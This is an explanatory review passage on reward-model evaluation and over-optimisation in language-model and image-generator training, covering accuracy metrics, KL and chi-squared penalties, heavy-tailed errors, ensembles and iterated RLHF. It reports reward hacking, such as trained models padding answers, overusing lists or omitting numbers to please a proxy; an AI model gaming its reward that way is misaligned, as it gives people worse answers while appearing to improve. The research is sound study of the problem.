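Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what accuracy should imply under regressional Goodhart with normal errors. The proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward has variance σ_r² and the noise has variance σ², the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

d = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²).

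Accuracy is the probability that the noise does not reverse the order of two random answers. Wen and colleagues calculated it numerically, but it also has an exact formula. The difference in true reward between two answers and the difference in their proxy scores are both normal, with a correlation of √d. Two such variables have the same sign with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy's gain that is real |
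|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

In the earlier best-of-n example without the rare flaw, half the gain was real, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%. If all errors were like the ones in that example, a developer would need to know only the accuracy. Two reward models with the same accuracy would lose the same share of their gains, and true reward would never fall.

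### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

To see whether real reward models behave this way, Wen and colleagues trained ten of them from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a language model against each reward model, by best-of-n with 1,280 answers per prompt and by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model. A ratio of 1 means that optimising the proxy raised the gold score as much as optimising the gold model did, and a negative ratio means that it lowered the gold score.

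The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies tended to give better results, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different ones. As the best-of-n search widened, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, although the accuracies were similar. Wen and colleagues therefore suspect that forms of Goodhart's law other than the regressional one were involved, but they did not test which.

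Accuracy may predict even less outside this experiment. Random label noise resembles the simple error in the formula, but many reward models also have systematic biases, such as favouring long answers. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, the reward models had similar accuracies, and accuracy correlated less strongly with best-of-n results than when they varied the size of the reward model.

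### Which benchmark designs track the loss

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a better test. They worked mainly with mathematics problems, because a computer can check the answers and no gold model is needed. For each of 14 public reward models, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. They then calculated a "degree of overoptimization",

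γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx.

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the true reward when the true standard picks the answers, and g is the true reward when the reward model picks them. Both curves follow Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, and the integrals run from 0 to the largest x tested. If g is half of f everywhere, γ is 0.5. A reward model that picks no better than chance has a γ of about 1, even if its picks never get worse as the search widens. So γ measures all the gain a reward model fails to deliver, including shortfalls that don't come from over-optimisation.

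Reward models with a low γ also gave better results in best-of-64 and in PPO, where γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation (r² > 0.7). The PPO result is more informative because best-of-64 is nearly the same procedure that produced γ.

Calculating γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs that need fewer. The table shows how well reward models' scores on some of these designs predicted γ for one of the study's two language models.

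| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person (as in *RewardBench*) | One from an early GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from GPT-4o in different styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
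| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that the right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible in anything except correctness, that each problem needs several comparisons, and that the answers should come from many models.

One reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on the *RewardBench* design, where the human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or parts of words) and were much shorter than the wrong answers. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length, the score fell to 20.2%, so the reward model had probably been favouring short answers. When used to pick the best of 64 answers, it chose a correct one only 26.2% of the time, the worst result of the 14 reward models. A Qwen reward model that scored 66.4% on the *RewardBench* design chose a correct answer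 52.8% of the time.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark purely to match γ. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached 0.83 for PPO results. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, since γ comes from best-of-n sampling and PPO results also depend on other factors. The evidence is thin, however. Each language model was trained with PPO on only nine or ten reward models, and for one language model the resulting scores all lay between 26.0% and 30.2%, so a few small changes in the scores could reverse the order of the two designs.

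They also tested their approach on programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. It predicted results better than *RewardBench* in both areas, although the relationship for safety was not statistically significant by r².

### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training target. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low *reward variance*, which means that the scores differ little across the answers the language model is likely to give.

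Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it wrongly ranks C above B and its accuracy is 67%.

Reinforcement learning strengthens an answer in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. A scores only 0.01 above average with the perfectly accurate reward model, and 0.63 above with the less accurate one. In this example, the true reward at first rises 45 times as fast with the less accurate model. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter in best-of-n, where both reward models pick A whenever it is among the candidates.

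Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but rescaling does not always help. A reward model may give widely different scores to pieces of gibberish that the language model almost never writes, while giving nearly equal scores to the likely answers.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. In this failure the true reward rises too slowly, rather than falling as it does in over-optimisation.

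The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model as the true reward. They trained the proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own outputs and other models' answers. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The figures below were measured before training, with all scores on a common scale.

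| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

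Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. They note that other sets of reward models could give a different relationship.

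Proxies that were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the outputs of the model being trained were poor training targets and tended to cause reward hacking. But Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on the outputs of the model being trained, probably because their ten reward models had all learned from the same prompts and answers, so none had an advantage on a particular model's outputs.

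### Benchmark scores and the choice of language model

Variance depends on the language model as well as on the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models and found that the best one changed with the language model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models that led on the original *RewardBench* scored 20 or more points lower on the new test. For questions with several correct answers, the benchmark also checks whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones, which ordinary accuracy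 does not measure.

Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results. They were also a useful guide to PPO results, but those could drop sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported a worse mismatch for the original *RewardBench*, where higher scores among the top reward models went with poorer results after reinforcement learning. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses both benchmarks to test new methods.

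### Evaluation metrics and reward models as one problem

Translation researchers were testing learned metrics against human ratings years before these benchmarks appeared. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models are the same kind of tool, since both estimate how good people would find a generated text. Both can also pick up irrelevant cues such as length. Yet he found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in either field came from the other.

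To show what reward-model researchers could gain, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark for translation. The task was to pick which of two similarly rated translations people had rated higher. He compared CometKiwi with the two language models that had done best on the benchmark.

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
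| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The small metric won clearly for translations into Chinese and roughly tied for first into German, but came last for both directions into English.

Gehrmann also asked language models whether a summary was supported by its source article. Their answers correlated with people's at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on the same kind of data. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. The two models probably share many errors, as related translation metrics do.

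These experiments support sharing methods between the fields, but they measure only agreement with human judgements. Gehrmann did not train any system on the metrics, and WMT's automatic ranking, which included CometKiwi, had overrated a system trained on similar metrics. He acknowledges this limit and, citing Goodhart's law, advises against merging the two fields or replacing one tool with the other.

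### How much optimisation accuracy can cover

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the relevant comparisons also changed as optimisation pressure increased. They sorted answers by gold score and tested which pairs gave the most useful accuracy figure. These were pairs of a middling and a poor answer for best-of-n, and pairs of an excellent and a middling answer for PPO, which pushed the language model further. A benchmark of easy comparisons therefore tests a reward model mostly on answers that a well-trained language model no longer gives.

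In this test, a reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results better when a KL penalty kept the language model closer to its starting point. The rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a moderate penalty and 0.63 with a larger one. However, the most accurate reward model was less likely to give the best result when there was a penalty.

Accuracy is thus a reasonable guide for telling clearly better reward models from clearly worse ones when best-of-n uses up to about 1,000 answers, or roughly 6 nats. It is a weaker guide for reinforcement learning, and is most useful there when training is short or has a moderate KL penalty. The studies give no equivalent limit in nats for reinforcement learning, and the best-of-n limit does not apply to it.

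Accuracy does not predict where true quality will peak, even for best-of-n. The rare flaw in the earlier best-of-n example ruins a search through 1,000 answers, but it can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, because only 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed answer.

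## Remedies tested on language-model reward models

To limit over-optimisation without knowing where true quality will peak, researchers have tried keeping the language model close to its starting point, combining several reward models, training the reward model differently, and collecting new judgements as the outputs change. In most of these experiments, a larger reward model or another language model judged the results, so the evidence about what people would prefer is mostly indirect.

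### The KL penalty

The usual remedy is a KL penalty of strength β, which means that an answer the starting model would rarely give needs a higher reward to be worth producing. The reward model was trained on ordinary answers, so it should be most reliable when the language model stays close to its starting point.

The penalty limits how far training goes but does not correct the reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it was no better than stopping training early. The penalty also discourages good changes along with bad ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the model to move away from its starting point when they can be confident that this is an improvement.

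A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can therefore also reduce the model's final performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model judged its answers. With a single proxy reward model trained on partly wrong labels, a penalty weight (β) of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but considerably lowered the final gold score.

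*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback in tasks where fixed rules, instead of a learned reward model, check the answers. In one setting, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Among answers that pass the check, the penalty ties the trained model to the starting model's mix of real solutions and hacks. That helps only if training without the penalty would have produced a worse mix.

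### Why the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a small KL divergence does not always prevent severe reward hacking. Whether it does depends on how quickly extreme proxy scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

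Kwa and colleagues show that if errors in the reward model make the starting model's proxy scores heavy-tailed, some other model has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If true quality is light-tailed, that model's true quality exceeds the starting model's by at most an amount that approaches zero as the KL divergence does.

In an invented example of this, a model occasionally gives an answer with a huge error, which raises its average proxy score by 10, and otherwise answers as before. The starting model gives an answer with an error of x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−x) in the light-tailed case.

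| Error of the rare answer | How often the trained model gives it | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence is roughly the frequency of the rare answer times the logarithm of the factor by which that frequency has risen. The frequency falls to a tenth from each row to the next. With the heavy tail, the logarithm rises only from about 12 to 16 and then to 21, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows about tenfold each time, which offsets the fall in frequency. The general proof works in the same way, raising the chance of a score above t to c/t, which adds at least c to the average in the limit, and then letting t grow.

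Kwa and colleagues also prove that true quality can avoid collapse under strong optimisation. If the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the best model under a KL penalty rises without limit as the penalty's weight β approaches zero.

However, independence is a demanding condition. Suppose true quality is standard normal, and the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. An extremely high proxy score almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, so the expected quality of the selected answers stops rising at 1. (The limit is 1 because better middling answers need a smaller error to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as 0.) They think a similar dependence between error and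 quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, although heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models are another possibility.

To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, researchers examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 answers from a chat model but were ambiguous for random text. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normal.

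They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Giving the best text they found as the answer 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million answers at the same divergence. The search found no way to raise the reward much with little KL divergence, but a stronger search might. The test used no human judgements because it concerned only the spread of the scores.

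The theorem proves that bad models with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during ordinary training. They are more worried about developers adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A model could then keep raising its reward by making rare hacks more extreme, and give up ordinary quality to stay within the limit.

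Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails. Researchers already do this when training game-playing systems, by clipping every change in score to between −1 and 1. But a limit can introduce error if the true goal has extreme values. For example, a share-trading program with capped rewards could be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one.

### A distance that penalises rare outputs more heavily

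Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different distance in *Correlated Proxies*. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it matches their goal under familiar behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys as long as people drive normally.

One definition of reward hacking applies to *r-correlated* proxies, whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under a base policy, such as the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy, this one allows a useful proxy to be badly wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely or never produces.

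Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the average, under the base policy, of (r − 1)², where r is the frequency of a kind of behaviour under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. Because of the squaring, it grows very quickly when a rare behaviour becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example above, it is about 10,000 in the first row, 100,000 in the second and a million in the third, while the KL divergence falls.

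This distance leads to a guarantee, which takes three steps to derive.

1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. If the new policy has a χ² divergence of D from the base policy, the average of Z can rise by at most √D.
3. Subtracting the largest possible contribution from Z leaves

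gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)] / r.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 at D = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain needs D = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, which no longer guarantees any improvement. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is closer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the penalty's strength as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

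Laidlaw and colleagues also measure the distance between policies differently. Instead of comparing the probabilities of individual actions, as the usual penalty does, they compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. This matters because a small change in actions can have a large effect. For example, a driver who turns the wheel slightly at a bad moment may end up off the road.

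The method was tested on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and a language model, and each result was judged by a true reward function that was not used in training. Penalties on occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities in all four. The χ² version often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength.

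Developers cannot calculate the guarantee exactly. They have to estimate the correlation r, because it depends on the unknown true reward, and use a separate discriminator network to estimate the distance between occupancy measures. An error in either estimate could make the penalty too weak.

### Scoring with several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can compare their scores and distrust an answer that only one of them likes. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble:

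- Mean optimisation uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The invented scores below show what each rule would choose, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
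| B: fluent nonsense | 3.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C: a neat list that misses the question | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

If the choice is between A and B, the mean ranks B higher because one reward model overrates it badly, while the other two rules rank A higher. If C is available, all three rules select it, because all three reward models overrate it by about the same amount and their agreement looks like confidence.

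Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models trained on the same comparisons, but with different random starting values and example orders. The gold model labelled the comparisons, and in some tests the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by 70–75% when they were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

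The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it and hardly affected the final gold score. The single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps to explain why the rules gave different results. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty-weighted rule. Training on the mean had moved the language model towards answers that some members overrated. Four or five members gave most of the benefit, and ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the language model.

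### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with reward models trained on human choices. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the sample of text each model saw. They then trained five reward models from each one, again varying the seed. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in reward-model training.

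The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time when picking the best of 16.

The table shows how often summaries chosen by best-of-n beat those from the starting model. Best-of-n used the largest reward models and averaged the scores in each ensemble. A still larger reward model judged the summaries.

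| Reward used to choose the summary | Wins |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. A second judge, a PaLM 2 language model not trained on the same comparisons, revealed more of these declines. The first judge probably shared some errors with the reward models it was checking.

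The researchers then described five hacks that even the more varied ensembles had failed to prevent. A chat model trained for helpfulness gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to contradict but less informative.

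Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reveal uncertainty well for borderline cases but not for outputs far from the training data, where all the members can extend the same pattern too far. For example, people had chosen slightly longer summaries, and training turned this small preference into a large change in length, which all the members of an ensemble rewarded.

The different labels may also help explain why Coste and colleagues' results looked better. Their labels and their final scores came from the same gold model. If that model scored lists too highly, adding lists would have counted as an improvement. The reversed labels were random errors, so they did not reproduce a preference that many people share.

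*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why ensembles help. If a proxy's scores are close to the true reward on the starting model's outputs, the gain from optimising the proxy carries over to the true reward, up to a limit that depends on how close they are. Averaging reward models from different training runs reduces the errors that differ between them but, as with translation metrics, not the errors they share.

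Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every member has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less compute because they share one large network and add several small output layers or sets of adjustable parameters. Another option, weight averaging, averages each parameter across the reward models to produce a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has used only models with the same pretraining, so it lacks the variety in pretraining that helped most in their tests.

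### Preventing extreme scores when training the reward model

A reward model's predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so one member of an ensemble could score every answer to a question 5 points higher than the others do. That member might then never give the lowest score, so it would have no effect under the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty for each pair of answers, proportional to the square of the sum of their two scores.

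Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a related penalty to make a single reward model more reliable, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trace the unreliability to the Bradley–Terry training objective, which, as in DPO, favours ever wider gaps between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A gap of 5 already implies a 99.3% chance of the right choice, but widening it to 10 still lowers the loss slightly.

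A reward model calculates its score from its internal representation of the answer, which is a long list of numbers. Hong and colleagues found that standard training makes the size of these representations vary too much between answers, which can produce extreme scores. Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, penalises the reward model when the scores in a training batch do not add up to zero. A single score of 20 among scores near zero would incur a penalty, but scores of 20 and −20 would cancel out, so the penalty does not directly prevent every extreme score.

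Hong and colleagues ran controlled tests in which a gold reward model supplied the true preferences. They checked the reward models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with answers from familiar and unfamiliar language models, and their method was more robust in all four combinations. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and better data, the method improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%.

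The method also helped when the reward model was used to train a language model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model acts as the judge, answers became 40% shorter while the win rate rose by 7%. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because it concerns the trained model's outputs, and the shorter answers suggest that the model relied less on padding. However, the evaluation did not include human judges.

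Hong and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model gets better on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data, which is closer to overfitting. Their penalty addresses that problem, but it cannot correct a preference for the wrong feature if the labels already contain it.

### Training on outputs that fool the reward model

Developers can also make a reward model more robust through adversarial training, which R-LPIPS used for images. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several forms of this training and used the resulting reward models to train Llama language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

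A language-model judge preferred the answers from models trained with rewards hardened by adversarial training, and those models also had a lower KL divergence from their starting points. Stronger adversarial training reduced this divergence further but did not produce significantly better answers than medium-strength training.

The KL divergence may be smaller because the hardened reward model has fewer flaws to exploit, as the researchers suggest. It may also be smaller because the reward model's scores differ less between likely answers, which would slow training, according to Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance. A language model that has moved less from its starting point can outperform one trained past its peak, even if both reward models have the same flaws. Comparing the language models at the same KL divergence would help separate these explanations.

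How well adversarial training works also depends on the attacks used to find bad outputs. The image metrics showed that a metric can resist one attack and still be weak against another, and a language model in training may find a flaw that the attacks missed.

### Collecting new judgements as the outputs change

Developers can also collect judgements of the trained model's current outputs and train a new reward model on those judgements. Anthropic's researchers did this when their reward model became unreliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in its training data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this approach over four rounds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each round had four steps.

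1. The current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. No people took part.
3. A new proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main tests, learned from these choices.
4. PPO trained a language model with 410 million parameters on the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very small KL penalty.

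The best method kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the language model from its original state each round. Its gold score at a given KL divergence rose with each round, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. The gains shrank in later rounds, and for most methods they were slight after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round.

The clearest improvement was at large distances. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round it stayed positive there, whether the reward model learned from all the comparisons, only the newest 1,000, or an equal-sized sample of the full set.

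Keeping all the data gives the reward model four times as many comparisons, which would help even if they were not new. The reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first round's, so its improvement suggests that judgements of the changed outputs help even without additional data. Keeping all the data still worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

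Average scores hid some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at large KL divergences, and they did so fastest in the first round.

Restarting the language model mattered as much as replacing the reward model. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, over-optimisation in the early rounds was hard to undo. The model's outputs became less varied, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

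Gao and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that each further round of replacing the proxy would add less than the one before. The shrinking gains fit this prediction, but the experiment does not test it directly, because Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round instead of splitting one distance into short stages. A model that continued from the previous round could therefore over-optimise before it received a new reward model.

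More rounds would not necessarily make the process settle. Wolf and colleagues note that a known theorem guarantees steady convergence if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a small change in the reward can lead to very different behaviour.

In the same study, Wolf and colleagues tested three alternatives to using only the latest reward model: averaging the scores of the reward models from all the rounds, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly improved on the latest one alone, and parameter averaging differed from the ensemble only at middle distances. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score both did much better, and came close to the result of keeping all the comparisons.

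These comparisons used the same language model, gold model and number of labels per round, although the ensembles needed more computation. They did not include adversarial training or sum-to-zero regularisation. The members of these ensembles were trained on data from different rounds, so the results do not directly contradict those of Coste and colleagues.

New labels from human judges would cost far more than those in this experiment and could repeat earlier mistakes. If people tended to choose confident answers without checking them, each round would collect more choices with the same bias. The new reward model would get better at predicting those choices, so its scores could come to match people's approval while the answers remained wrong.

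## Image generators trained on human-preference scores

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a gold model supplied all the new judgements. Developers of text-to-image generators have collected large numbers of human judgements, mostly by asking people to choose between two images made from the same prompt. They fit a reward model to these choices and train the generator to produce images that the reward model scores highly. These generators also over-optimise, and the damage is often visible in the images. Even so, researchers have mostly tested their remedies with other learned scores, and only occasionally with human viewers.

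### Fitting a score to choices between images

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (the second version of the Human Preference Score) all date from 2023. Each starts from a network that had already learned to relate images to text, and its makers trained that network to give a higher score to the image that people chose. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that the three training objectives look different on paper but reduce to the same formula. If the chosen image scores a and the rejected one scores b, the loss is

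ln(1 + e^(b − a)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen image leads by 2.

The table compares the three scores with HPSv3, the successor that Ma and colleagues built. The last column shows how often each score is higher for the image people chose, on a test set that includes images from newer generators.

| Score | Starting network | Choices in its main dataset | Accuracy |
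|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | 76.9% |

The older scores are much better at ranking whole generators than at judging single images. HPSv2's ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, because errors on single images largely cancel out in an average over thousands. Training doesn't benefit from this averaging because it depends on the scores of individual images.

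### Training within a group of images

Most of these experiments use a policy gradient method, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes a generator's high-scoring outputs more probable. The method uses only the scores, so the reward model doesn't have to be differentiable. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to FLUX.1-dev, an open generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps.

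1. The generator makes eight images for one prompt. A little fresh noise at each step makes the images differ and gives each step a probability.
2. The reward model scores the eight images.
3. The computer subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the image's *advantage*.
4. Training makes the steps that led to images with positive advantages more probable, and the other steps less probable. A KL penalty and a cap on each update limit the change.

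Suppose four images score 0.330, 0.331, 0.331 and 0.332. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four images that score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 get the same advantages, although the gaps between their scores are a hundred times as large.

### Over-saturated images and the win-rate remedy

When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a newer reward model, the images shifted more gradually to an unnaturally dark style while the score rose. Combining HPSv2 with a second reward for matching the prompt reduced the over-saturation but did not eliminate it.

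Wang and colleagues blame the normalisation in step 3. Images made from the same prompt often look alike, so a reward model gives them nearly equal scores. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages, which they call *illusory advantages*. The generator then learns from the reward model's noise and biases.

One remedy is to compare the images in pairs. A separate model picks the better image in each pair, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons, which raised the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

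Wang and colleagues also calculated win rates from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new model. The table's second column shows how well the images met the requirements in 600 prompts, as judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other columns show learned scores of image quality.

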